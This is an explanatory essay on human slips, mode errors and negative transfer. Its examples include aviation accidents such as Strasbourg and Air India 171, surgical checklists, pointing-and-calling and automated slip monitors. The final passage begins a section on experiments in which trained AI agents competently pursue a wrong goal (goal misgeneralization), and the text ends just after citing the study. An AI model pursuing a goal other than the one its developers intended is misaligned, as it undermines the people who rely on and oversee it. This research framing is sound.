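The pattern seems to extend beyond aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions for people using cars and computers. Control errors in the two settings were very similar, and the categories for control errors carried over better than the categories for errors in reading instruments.

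Designers have since introduced controls that pilots can tell apart by touch. The difference in feel helps when a pilot wants the gear lever and reaches for the wrong place. It should help less when the pilot has started the flap routine by mistake, because the flap lever then feels as expected. The Dash 8 incident, some seventy years after Fitts and Jones's study, may have been this second kind of error.

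### Negative transfer

Pilots who move between aircraft with different layouts also face negative transfer, in which earlier learning worsens performance on a new task or device. It is most likely when the old response is well practised and the new situation presents a familiar cue but requires a different response.

| New equipment | Familiar cue? | Old response still correct? | Likely effect of earlier practice |
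|---|---|---|---|
| Same controls in the same places | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Same-looking panel with two buttons swapped | Yes | No | Harms |
| Completely different kind of control | No | No | Little effect |

In the remapping experiment with Phoenician letters, a small-scale version of the swapped buttons, people short of time went back to the old keys. A new control that looks completely unfamiliar can therefore be safer for a practised operator than one that looks almost the same as the old one.

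Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents*, tested this idea after an operator died in a steelworks. Investigators suspected that he had treated a changed machine like the one he knew. Besnard and Cacitti recreated the suspected error in an experiment and found that errors were more likely when the new interface did nothing to inhibit the old way of working. They argue that experts reuse familiar actions to save effort and accept that an old procedure may not fit a new problem exactly. A new device is therefore dangerous when it looks familiar enough that operators use the old procedure.

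The experiment shows that a change of interface could have produced the operator's error, but not that it did. He may instead have been distracted or misunderstood what the machine was doing. The participants also lack his years of practice, so the effect might be stronger in a factory, and they face no danger, so they might be less careful.

Learning a new skill can also damage the old one. *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, by Raissi, Dimara and colleagues, reports interviews with people who switch between devices or operating systems. Their most common complaint was that a newly learned interface disrupted their typing on the old one. In an experiment with abstract keyboard layouts, learning a slightly different layout made people significantly worse at the whole original layout, not only at the keys that had changed. If this applies to other equipment, a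 pilot or factory worker who alternates between two similar machines may perform worse on both than someone who uses only one.

Negative transfer also explains why better designs can cause accidents. Norman (1980) pointed out in *Errors in Human Performance* that with enough experience, people come to find an awkward arrangement natural. Replacing it with a more logical one makes the machine easier for beginners, but existing staff must override a practised response and may be the people most at risk for a while.

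Operators can also carry over a rule rather than a movement. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators turned off emergency pumps that had started automatically. According to Norman, they had been told to do this in other situations to protect the equipment. They meant to turn off the pumps, so their error was a mistake, not a slip, and checking that they had the right switch would not have helped.

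### What investigators cannot recover

At Gatwick, the co-pilot pulled the same levers back twice in about two seconds, first by mistake and then deliberately. Flight recorders store a pilot's movements but not his intentions, and the investigators could tell the two pulls apart largely because he said aloud that he had made an error and survived to explain himself. Without his account, they could have concluded from the data that he chose to stop, changed his mind and then chose to stop again.

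Some acts are clearer evidence of a slip than others. A pilot who raises the flaps when the commander has called for the gear has almost certainly made a slip, because nobody would normally want to do that just after take-off. Physical evidence can also mislead, since people sometimes change it. Norman repeats reports that military pilots stayed in burning aircraft to reset switches or memorise panel readings before the accident hearing.

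Incident reports also rarely show how often operators do the same thing correctly. In a 2006 report on another flap error, the AAIB suggested that airlines were under-reporting such errors because crews usually corrected them before anything serious happened. It recommended using recorded flight data to measure how common the errors were, and the British regulator agreed to encourage this.

If the airline with the five listed errors made 1,000 flights a day during the roughly 880 days they cover, its rate would be about one error in 180,000 flights. If only one error in ten led to a published report, the true rate would be about one in 18,000. The flight numbers and the reporting rate are assumptions, since neither is given in the reports. Even the higher rate is far below the rough estimate of one slip in 130 routine actions from the diaries, but diarists recorded trivial slips, and pilots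 have procedures and a colleague to help them avoid errors.

Which errors people report may also depend on the penalty. Norman cites a study of American navy pilots in which running off a taxiway at night ranked as the error most damaging to a career. Saving a landing from an approach that the pilot should have abandoned ranked near the bottom for career damage and first for fun. A safety office that relied on voluntary reports could easily hear too little about the errors that most damaged pilots' careers and about those they enjoyed.

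Missing counts also make it hard to test Norman's suspicion that more skilled people are more likely to slip. Experienced pilots appear in many incident reports, but airline pilots usually have thousands of hours, so this is weak evidence that skill makes slips more likely. A proper test would require knowing how many hours pilots had when the same take-offs went normally.

Hindsight can make an accident look simpler than it was. When two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977, contributing factors included long duty hours, worsening weather, poor radio communication and confusion over which exit one aircraft should take. Norman, drawing on a pilots' association report, argues that none of these was enough to cause the accident alone. Pilots often fly when tired or in bad weather, but these conditions look like warnings only after a crash. An investigator who knows that a pilot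 pulled the wrong lever may give too much weight to a short conversation the pilot had that morning.

### Air India 171

The crash of Air India flight 171 shows why investigators need evidence of intention before calling an act a slip. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. According to AVweb's (2026) summary of the preliminary report, the two switches that control fuel to the engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" about one second apart. The switches later moved back to "run", but too late to prevent the crash. The voice recorder captured one pilot asking the other about the cutoff, and the other saying he had not done it.

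The preliminary report did not establish why the switches had moved. A pilot who had unknowingly cut off the fuel might deny it, but so might one who had done it deliberately or one who had not touched the switches. The exchange is therefore consistent with a slip but does not favour that explanation over the others.

Later findings have narrowed the possibilities but not settled the question. aero.de's *Indien* (2026) reported in August that, according to India's aviation minister, an examination had found nothing abnormal in the switches, while tests of the complete thrust control module continued. A pilot must lift each switch before moving it, and guards on either side protect against accidental contact. In July 2025, the head of the American aviation regulator ruled out accidental movement, but his statement was not a finding of the Indian investigation.

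Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026) reported that the Indian government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the investigation was in its final stage. The investigators had by then prepared a transcript of the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reported that an Indian pilots' federation asked them at the end of that month to examine an electrical failure that the aircraft had suffered in January 2022, though the federation did not claim that the failure had caused the crash. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported that the authorities had set no date for publishing the final report. The crash cannot be counted as an action slip until investigators establish why the switches moved.

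## Mode errors in text editors, cockpits and cars

Negative transfer arises when a person moves from one machine to another. A similar conflict can arise on a single machine if its controls do different things at different times. In a mode error, someone does what would be right if the device were in a different state.

Norman took the name "mode error" from early text editors, which had a text mode for entering words and a command mode for giving instructions. In one experimental editor, anyone who tried to insert the word *edit* while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and could not get it back. This could happen if *e* selected all the text, *d* deleted it, *i* began an insertion and *t* was inserted. An undo command that reversed only the latest change would then remove the *t* without restoring the manuscript.

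The person in this example wanted to add a word, chose the right keys and pressed them accurately. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, stresses that such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the device's state and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on that state.

Practice makes the error faster and harder to catch. At 60 words a minute, a typist enters four letters in less than a second, probably before noticing that the screen looks wrong. A beginner who hunts for each key may see the text vanish after the second letter. Practised users who nearly always find the editor in text mode are also likely to stop checking the mode, especially if the indicator is a small word at the edge of the screen.

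### Pilots who lost track of the automation

By 1980, Norman had noticed that mode errors seemed more likely with computers, as computer displays were starting to replace conventional instruments. Airliners soon got flight management systems, computers that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots enter. Pilots can also give the autopilot simpler targets, such as a heading or a rate of descent. Each of these is a separate mode, and some modes change without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

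Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots coped with this system on the Boeing 737-300. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Two-thirds of these pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Experience seemed to help, as 79% of pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft reported surprises, compared with about 40% of those with more.

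Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Earl Wiener found something similar in an earlier survey of volunteers, though. About 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on that aircraft said its automation still surprised them. A surprise is not necessarily an error, so neither survey gives a rate of mode errors.

Sarter and Woods asked the pilots to describe particular incidents that had surprised them. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command. Most often, the pilots had set a rate of climb or descent, the airspeed had drifted too far from its target, and the autopilot had switched to a different mode to protect the aircraft. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply.

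Pilots complained more often about entering data than about uncommanded mode changes. They sent 54 reports about data entry, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. But uncommanded changes are the hardest to catch. Someone who presses a button expects a result and may notice if it does not come. In Norman's account of monitoring, a pilot who expects no change has nothing to compare with what happened. After such a change, remembering the last mode selected misleads the pilot about the current one.

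Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but some still had difficulty with automatic mode changes near the end of their training. For example, when the aircraft levelled off, the system began holding that altitude, and the pilots had to select a climb mode again to go higher. Experienced pilots had reported the same kinds of difficulty in the survey.

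Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible automation demands more of pilots. When a system has more modes, pilots must know more about it and also keep track of which mode it is in.

### The descent near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain during its approach, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, when about 800 would have kept it on the correct slope.

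The A320's pilots could set a descent as either a vertical speed or an angle, using the same knob and small window for both. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute, so 3,300 appeared as 33, while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3. The digits were about three times as large as the letters that showed which mode was active. The captain had correctly worked out beforehand that the approach needed an angle of 3.3 degrees.

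The airline's procedure was to select the angle mode before turning towards the runway. The captain may have delayed this because the vertical-speed mode was paired with heading control, which made it easier to follow air traffic control's instructions. He then turned too tightly, and both pilots concentrated on getting back to the correct line. He began the descent at the right place, but the autopilot was almost certainly still in vertical-speed mode. The aircraft hit the mountain just under a minute later.

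The commission could not establish a single explanation with certainty. It kept three, which involve different kinds of error.

| Explanation of the descent rate | Commission's judgement | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The captain thought the angle mode was active because he had forgotten to change mode or had pressed the wrong button | Quite probable | A lapse or slip, leading to a mode error |
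| The captain knew that vertical-speed mode was active but mechanically set the "33" from his earlier briefing | Quite probable | A slip without a false belief about the mode |
| The mode button was faulty, or the autopilot received a different value from the one set | Not very probable | No error in setting the descent |

Not all later summaries keep this doubt. *Airbus A320-111*, a page by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that the mode error was "not conclusively established". Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* states as fact that the crew did not notice which mode they were in.

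Incident records gave the commission some grounds for preferring a crew error. It estimated that crews selected the wrong mode and failed to notice for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The fault that corrupted the descent value had occurred about once in a million hours. The mode error was therefore about ten times as likely before considering the evidence from this flight, although the commission warned that such records underestimate how often things go wrong. The figures do not help in choosing between the first two explanations.

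The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 on the A320, and the co-pilot had about 60 hours on it. The crash therefore does not fit the pattern of an expert making an error because of long practice on a machine. The A320 was the first airliner with an automatic angle mode, and Air Inter's pilots seldom needed it. Selecting the mode had probably not yet become routine for either pilot.

The position of the controls made this step easy to leave out. The mode button was in the middle of the panel, while the pilot set the number and started the descent with the knob on the right. The commission argued that people under pressure keep the actions that produce the result they want and drop the preliminary ones. Here, turning and pulling the knob was enough to make the aircraft descend. In the doughnut task, people similarly forgot to activate the first compartment before entering its settings,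 although they knew the procedure.

The pilots then missed several signs of trouble. The rate of descent turned amber on the main flight display about 40 seconds before the crash. The captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask why it was speeding up. The guidance bars on the same display were centred, which seemed to confirm that all was well. They showed that the autopilot was following its instructions, but not whether those were the instructions the captain had meant to give.

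### Cars that steer some of the time

Mode errors are also common with everyday products, such as remote controls and the cruise control in cars. Many newer cars combine adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, with lane centring, which helps steer. In some of these cars, lane centring can stop when the road markings fade, even though the speed control stays on.

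This is an uncommanded mode change, and much of what the driver feels stays the same. The car still slows behind traffic and speeds up when the road clears. A driver who believes that lane centring is still active may let the car drift, so the mode error is a failure to act. The only sign of the change may be a small dashboard symbol that has changed colour.

We cannot use the cockpit surveys to estimate how often drivers make this error, because airline pilots train on each type of aircraft and fly with a colleague who can check them, while a driver may have borrowed the car that morning. Researchers could measure the rate by asking drivers at random moments whether the car is steering and comparing their answers with the car's records.

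The overall proportion of correct answers would be misleading. Suppose lane centring is active on 95 of the 100 occasions when the researcher asks whether the car is steering. A driver who always answers yes is right 95% of the time but wrong on all five occasions when the belief could cause a crash. The useful figure is how often drivers say that the car is steering when it is not. A high figure would still not show why drivers believed it, since they might have overlooked the symbol or never learned that lane centring can stop by itself.

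### Slip or mistake?

Norman classified mode errors inconsistently. In his 1980 report, he counted misclassifying a situation as a mistake, because it happens before the person forms an intention. A year later he listed mode errors among slips, although he still attributed them to misreading the situation. Mode errors are hard to classify because a person can have a sound intention, such as inserting a word, but wrongly believe that the editor is in text mode.

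Whether a mode error is a slip or a mistake depends partly on what the person knows. Someone who understands both modes and would have named the current one if asked, but gives the usual response anyway, has made a slip. A driver who relies on lane centring without knowing that it can stop by itself has made a mistake, because the driver has a false belief about how the car works. Someone who understands both modes but has lost track of which is active is an intermediate case. If they failed to look, the error is more like other slips of inattention, which is how it fits Norman's later scheme.

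*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, draws a similar distinction. It attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding what the system does in that mode, and failing to predict what comes next. Someone who understands the automation perfectly could make only the first of these errors.

Experimenters can separate these cases by testing people's knowledge away from the task and then asking about the current mode during it. In the simulator sessions that Sarter and Woods observed, instructors stopped the flight to question the crews. Some pilots could operate the system by following "recipes" but could not explain why their inputs worked. Others could describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal take-off but had trouble working out what the throttles would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. A simple quiz can therefore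 miss a gap in understanding that matters only in an unusual situation. Asking about the mode also has a drawback, because the question prompts a check that the person might have omitted.

Accident investigators usually have to use recordings to infer what a crew believed. The airline's procedures required pilots to announce changes of autopilot mode, but the Strasbourg pilots did not. The flight data alone fitted both of the commission's leading explanations. The commission could probably have ruled one out if the captain had said that he was using the angle mode or that he was staying in vertical speed.

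### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to reduce mode errors is to have fewer modes. In an editor without a command mode, typing a word can't trigger commands by accident, but users need another way to give them. Removing the angle mode from the A320 would have prevented pilots from confusing it with the vertical speed mode. But they would have had to convert each slope into a vertical speed, which depends on how fast the aircraft is flying, and could have made arithmetic mistakes.

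Designers can also make a mode last only while the person holds a control. The Shift key produces capitals only while the typist holds it down, whereas Caps Lock stays on even after the typist has forgotten pressing it. Because the typist can feel the held key, they don't need to look at an indicator to know the mode is on. But holding a control occupies a finger, so this approach suits typing a few capitals better than flying a descent that lasts several minutes.

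People can also learn by touch about a state they are not holding in place themselves. In many airliners, the thrust levers move when the automatic system changes engine power, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel the change. The A320's levers stay still. The commission thought moving levers would have made very little difference at Strasbourg, because they would have moved in the direction the crew expected and stopped not far from the usual position.

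Designers can also give each mode its own control. Separate knobs for angle and vertical speed would let pilots feel or see which one they were using. But they would make the panel more crowded, and pilots could pick the wrong knob, as Fitts and Jones's pilots did with the flap and wheel controls. The A320 already had a similar problem, since the button for showing altitude in metres sat beside the descent knob and looked the same as the mode button.

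The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the chosen vertical speed or angle on the main flight display and changing the number in the window so that pilots could not confuse the two units. These changes would keep both modes and add no controls, but they help only a pilot who looks at the display. The French aviation authority acted before the cause was certain. Within a month of the crash, according to the Commission, it had told operators about the risk of confusing the two modes and asked them to check their procedures and their crews' knowledge.

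An alarm can help when the crew have stopped looking. Air Inter had chosen not to install a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, in its A320s. The commission calculated that one would have given a useful warning about 18 seconds before the crash. Crews take five or six seconds to respond on average, and the autopilot would have taken about seven more to stop the descent.

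However, the commission did not conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft. The common system of the time also gave false alarms on this approach at the speed the crew had been flying. The commission thought that pilots who had learned to expect these would have been extremely unlikely to respond to the real one. It thought a response highly likely if the airline had changed its procedures to avoid false alarms and trained crews to climb at every warning.

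## Trials of defences: forcing functions, checklists, pointing-and-calling

Defences against slips differ mainly in how much they rely on the person they protect. An interlock works however distracted the operator is. The aircraft that crashed near Strasbourg had no ground proximity alarm, but an alarm would have helped only if the crew had believed it. A checklist works only if someone stops to look, and advice to be careful relies on the same attention that was missing when the slip occurred.

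### Forcing functions

Cash machines that return the card before the money use a forcing function. Many other forcing functions are interlocks, which link two parts of a machine. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and most automatic cars will not leave "park" until the driver presses the brake.

Connectors with incompatible shapes also block wrong actions. For decades, hospitals used one small fitting, the Luer connector, on syringes, drips, feeding tubes and spinal needles. Staff could therefore connect liquid feed to a vein, and some doctors have injected an intravenous cancer drug into the spine, usually with fatal results. Newer international standards specify different fittings for different uses, so that the wrong pair will not join.

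Nobody lost a card once the cash machine returned it before the cash, but this is an easy case because customers want their cards back and have no reason to defeat the machine. Seat belts were a harder case. US regulators required most 1974 car models not to start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers who disliked belts fastened them and sat on top, or had the system disconnected. A heavy bag on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. By the end of 1974, Congress had barred regulators from requiring the device.

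Those drivers had decided not to wear the belt, so they were not making slips. An interlock that protects people who forget was only an obstacle to these drivers. Willing people also get round forcing functions when the equipment does not suit the work. A hospital that stocks both old and new connectors needs adapters to join them, and an adapter can make the wrong connection possible again.

Interlocks also need a condition that the machine can detect. A car can detect an unfastened belt, but not that the driver intends to buy fish on the way home. On airliners, sensors stop pilots from raising the wheels on the ground, where that is always wrong. Pilots raise the flaps on every flight, though, so a block that was too strict could stop them when they need to raise them. Most capture errors are similarly hard to block, because the routine that takes over is correct on other days.

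### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Checklists rely more on people than forcing functions do. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room to confirm points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the antibiotics and the count of sponges. The researchers compared patients treated before and after each hospital introduced the list.

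The results persuaded many health systems to adopt the checklist. In 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
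|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, chosen as pilot sites | 101, nearly all that operated |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Source of outcomes | Trained data collectors and clinical teams | Administrative health records |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |

The Ontario changes could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of death fell by 9%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths, at least when hospitals introduce checklists as Ontario's did.

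### Why the results differ

The two research teams argued about this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 BMJ debate (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, defending the checklist, pointed out that the Ontario figures include many minor operations on patients who went home the same day, few of whom would have died even without the checklist. But Urbach and colleagues had also analysed inpatients in 2014, and found that the inpatient death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, about the same proportional drop as for all patients.

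A better explanation is that the hospitals did different things under the same name. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, information about its own weak points and a visit from the researchers. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special programme or teaching. Its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The obvious objection, made in the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), is that such reports are unlikely to be accurate. The article carried remarks from an editorial on the study by Dr Leape of Harvard. In one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory.

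Deaths in the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose checklists were completed. Those patients were probably already more likely to survive, because a team has less time for a checklist when a patient is bleeding to death. The result is therefore weaker evidence for completing checklists than it looks.

The first study also has weaknesses, because it had no comparison group and staff knew that researchers were studying them. At one hospital, complications fell unusually far, from 21.4% to 5.5%. Without that hospital, the overall fall would have been from roughly 10% to 7%, which Haynes and colleagues found was still statistically significant.

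At another of the eight hospitals, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped in ways the six steps did not capture, such as by getting staff to talk to one another. Alternatively, something unrelated to the checklist may have improved results there, and could have done so at the other hospitals too.

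Later studies have not settled whether the surgical checklist reduces deaths. The one randomised trial that Urbach and Dimick cite covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. They criticise it for leaving out patients whose teams had not complied. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, hospitals that finished a training programme had 22% fewer deaths, while the state as a whole did not improve. Haynes and Gawande accept that such hospitals may be the ones able to improve, but argue that they still need a tool to do so.

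Deaths are a poor measure of slips, since most deaths have other causes. Completion of individual steps is a better one. In the first study, the proportion of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and completed sponge counts rose from 85% to 95%. Some staff may previously have skipped these steps by choice or for lack of a system, but a checklist should prevent forgetting. The study is therefore better evidence that checklists reduce omissions than that they save lives.

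### When the check becomes a habit

Airline pilots have used checklists far longer than surgeons, so their flights show what happens once a check is routine. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counted 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were due mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist written for it.

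The takeoff warning that backs up the checklist can also fail. In August 2008, an MD-82 attempted to take off from Madrid without its flaps set, and the warning did not sound. American crews had similar accidents in 1987 and 1988, and the warning system failed in both. Looking only at accidents makes checklists seem weaker than they are, because crews who find the flaps unset and set them do not appear in accident records.

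Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed 60 ordinary flights by three airlines from two countries. They recorded how crews used checklists and monitored the aircraft, and whether anyone caught deviations. They concluded that checklists and monitoring were less effective than people generally assume, according to a summary of Flight Safety Foundation's *Designing a better error trap* (2010).

Part of the reason is that checking can itself become a habit. After finding the flaps correctly set before thousands of take-offs, a pilot can answer "set" without looking. This is also a capture error, and it is hard for a colleague to notice because the habitual answer sounds the same as a considered one. A question whose answer varies, such as what the flap angle is for this take-off, should be harder to answer without looking than one whose answer is always "set".

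The same thing could explain some of Ontario's near-perfect compliance. A nurse can record truthfully that the team went through the list, even if nobody looked up while answering.

### Pointing-and-calling

Japanese railway workers use pointing-and-calling, which makes it harder to respond out of habit. A driver approaching a signal looks at it, points at it with an outstretched arm and says aloud what it shows. Station staff point along the platform before a train leaves. Steam locomotive drivers did something similar in the early twentieth century, and Japanese factories and building sites have since adopted the practice.

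The most often quoted figures for pointing-and-calling come from a 1994 experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, in which participants had to press the correct button. They pressed the wrong one 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called out, 1.5% when they only pointed, 1.0% when they only called out, and 0.38% when they did both.

Calling therefore seems to reduce errors more than pointing, and doing both seems to reduce them most. If each reduced errors by the same proportion when combined as it did alone, the combined error rate would be about 0.63%. The observed rate was lower by only one error in 400 presses, so confirming the difference would take many thousands of presses.

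The percentages do not show why pointing-and-calling works. Pointing makes a person look at the right object, and naming its state requires them to identify it. Both also take time, and a silent pause of the same length might provide some of the benefit, since people in the remapping experiments nearly always overcame the old response if they had a little over half a second to prepare. Testing that would require a comparison group that paused without pointing or speaking.

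A button-pressing experiment also cannot show how well pointing-and-calling works after 20 years of use. A train driver who passes the same green signal every morning may come to point and say "green" without taking it in. Calling out is harder to do absent-mindedly than glancing, but it can become routine too. New York subway conductors use a version that partly guards against this. They point at a striped board on the platform that is opposite them only if the train has stopped in the right place, so they have nothing to point at if it hasn't.

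### Pause, execute, confirm

British Airways tried to get a similar effect without the gestures. After reviewing its procedures for moving critical controls, it found that slips commonly involved speed and a lack of conscious thought. Its notice to pilots, which the AAIB quotes in its Gatwick report, told them to pause and consider what action was needed, carry it out methodically, and then confirm they had done it correctly.

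The pause gives the intended action time to override the habitual one, and the confirmation gives the pilot a chance to catch a slip while it can still be reversed. But the pilot has to remember to do both while a routine is running smoothly. The method also suits some controls better than others. Waiting a second before raising the wheels does no harm, but the Gatwick co-pilot had no time to wait, and the notice had been written for other kinds of selection.

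The slip at Gatwick soon after the notice cannot show whether notices help or whether, as the airline feared, discussing slips causes more of them. A trial could answer both questions by sending the notice to half of an airline's crews and counting wrong selections in the flight data. But wrong selections are rare. At the guessed rate of one in 18,000 flights, detecting a halving would take about 800,000 flights in each group. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need more than four years, and by then crews in the two groups would have talked to each other. Simulators could produce more errors sooner, though pilots who expect a test may be more careful.

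The AAIB based its suggestion that pilots mentally rehearse routines on a 1991 meta-analysis of mental practice and a 2006 study of how well airline pilots retain knowledge and skill. These studies are evidence that rehearsal improves performance, but not necessarily that it prevents slips by people who already perform well. What pilots rehearse probably matters too. The A300 crew who raised the flaps instead of the wheels had just rehearsed a response to a flap fault.

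### Reminders at the point of departure

Someone who means to leave a routine at a particular point can put a reminder there. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found that 75 of a random sample of 1,299 aviation incident reports (about 6%) described pilots' memory failures. They sorted the 75 reports into four themes, two of which were habit capture and an absence of cues. They attributed such errors to the way normal memory works in well-learned tasks, not to a lack of expertise.

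Two of the same researchers, Holbrook and Dismukes, then studied everyday life in *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks*. For a week, eight people recorded things they had meant to do later, reporting 29 successes and 40 failures. In 35% of the failures, the person had simply assumed they would remember, compared with 7% of the successes. People who had planned when, where and how to act were more likely to follow through.

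People had created reminders for 48% of the things they remembered to do and 38% of those they forgot, a smaller difference than one might expect. Timing may be part of the reason, as in the fish example. In 17 of the failures, something in the surroundings happened to remind people of the intention, but too late.

Holbrook and Dismukes say that their results agree with experiments on implementation intentions, a technique developed by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer. People using it decide where and when they will act and rehearse the link between that situation and the act, as in "when I reach the roundabout, I will turn left for the fish shop." In Norman's terms, this gives the weaker schema its own clear trigger at the roundabout, so it should need less activation to run.

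The diary cannot show that planning caused people to remember, because they planned more for things they considered important and also remembered those better. All eight diarists had graduate training in psychology, and they tended to record striking cases. Experiments on implementation intentions are stronger evidence because the researchers decide who makes a plan.

### Machines that watch for slips

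A machine that could infer what a person was trying to do could remind them only when they went wrong. Assistive robots might do this for people with dementia. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this ability built from 20,000 simulated episodes of household tasks, 12,000 of which contain errors.

The simulation divides each task into blocks and gives each block an activation level that falls as the task goes on:

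activation = 0.48 × 0.8^k + random noise

Here k is the block's place in the sequence, counting from zero. If the activation is below 0.30, the simulated person leaves the block out. At the published noise level (a standard deviation of 0.1), the person omits the first block about 4% of the time, the second 20% and the fourth 70%. Each block that isn't omitted has a 12% chance of a control failure, in which the person does something wrong, such as stirring with a fork. Wang and colleagues chose these settings, and then selected episodes, so that the mix of errors would resemble that of patients with strokes, brain injuries or dementia.

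The fading resembles Norman's, but in HelpMeOut "capture" means that the person applies the right action to an unrelated object and leaves the proper one untouched, for example slicing the bread when the task was to slice fruit. No stronger routine takes over. The program does not store how often the simulated person has done anything, so it could not produce a driver who goes home out of habit.

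Wang and colleagues gave each monitoring system the name of the task, the starting scene and the person's actions so far, and had it judge at every step whether an error had just occurred. Their best trained model raised its first alarm at the right step in 38% of the episodes with an error before the end of the task. It missed the error altogether in 52% of them, and it raised false alarms in 12% of the correct episodes. It missed 70% of captures, as Wang and colleagues define them. It did best when people went to an irrelevant cupboard and left empty-handed, raising the alarm on time in 83% of those cases.

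Large language models made the opposite error. On a smaller set of 60 episodes, four of the larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised a timely alarm in 42–50% of the faulty episodes when they could reason first, but they also raised alarms in 30–77% of the correct episodes. People judging the same episodes raised a timely alarm in 73% of the faulty ones and a false alarm in 17% of the correct ones. Later models may do better.

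Another program planned the best way to do a task and raised an alarm when the person's actions made the remaining plan longer. This did not help much either. The program raised false alarms in 62% of correct episodes, because people seldom do kitchen tasks in the most efficient way.

Such a monitor would be more useful to people who make errors often. Suppose the best trained model raises an alarm in 48% of faulty tasks and 12% of correct ones. About four in five alarms would be genuine for someone who makes errors in half of their tasks, but only about one in 26 for someone who makes errors in one task in 100. Most people would soon turn off a monitor with so many false alarms.

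People can do many household steps in any order, so Wang and colleagues count a step as omitted only when the person declares the task finished. A reminder at that point is early enough for someone who forgot to stir their coffee, but it may be too late for someone who left a pan on the stove.

The systems also had the advantage of receiving a perfect list of actions, whereas a robot would have to recognise them on camera. Loginova and Keller (2026) address the recognition problem in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* by editing simulated mistakes into first-person videos of real tasks. They added 102 mistakes and 27 corrections to 50 recordings. Their simulated people are more likely to omit steps near the end, as in post-completion errors, and up to a quarter less likely to notice a mistake in a demanding step.

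Loginova and Keller also use "capture error" loosely, grouping it with cases where the person does the intended step but gets a detail wrong. A monitor trained on either dataset would therefore have few examples of the everyday kind, in which the person correctly performs a different task from the one they intended. To detect these errors, it would need data on both what the person usually does and what they mean to do today. A car's navigation system has the intended destination if the driver enters the fish shop, and it gives a prompt just before the turn. But few people enter a destination for a road they drive every day.

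## Experiments on AI systems that keep to a learned routine

Researchers who train an AI system choose the situations it practises in and the reward it should pursue, so they know both its routine and its intended goal, unlike a monitor that watches a person cook. They can then change one detail and see whether the system keeps to its routine.

### A wrong goal, competently pursued

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it, using agents (here, programs trained by reinforcement learning).

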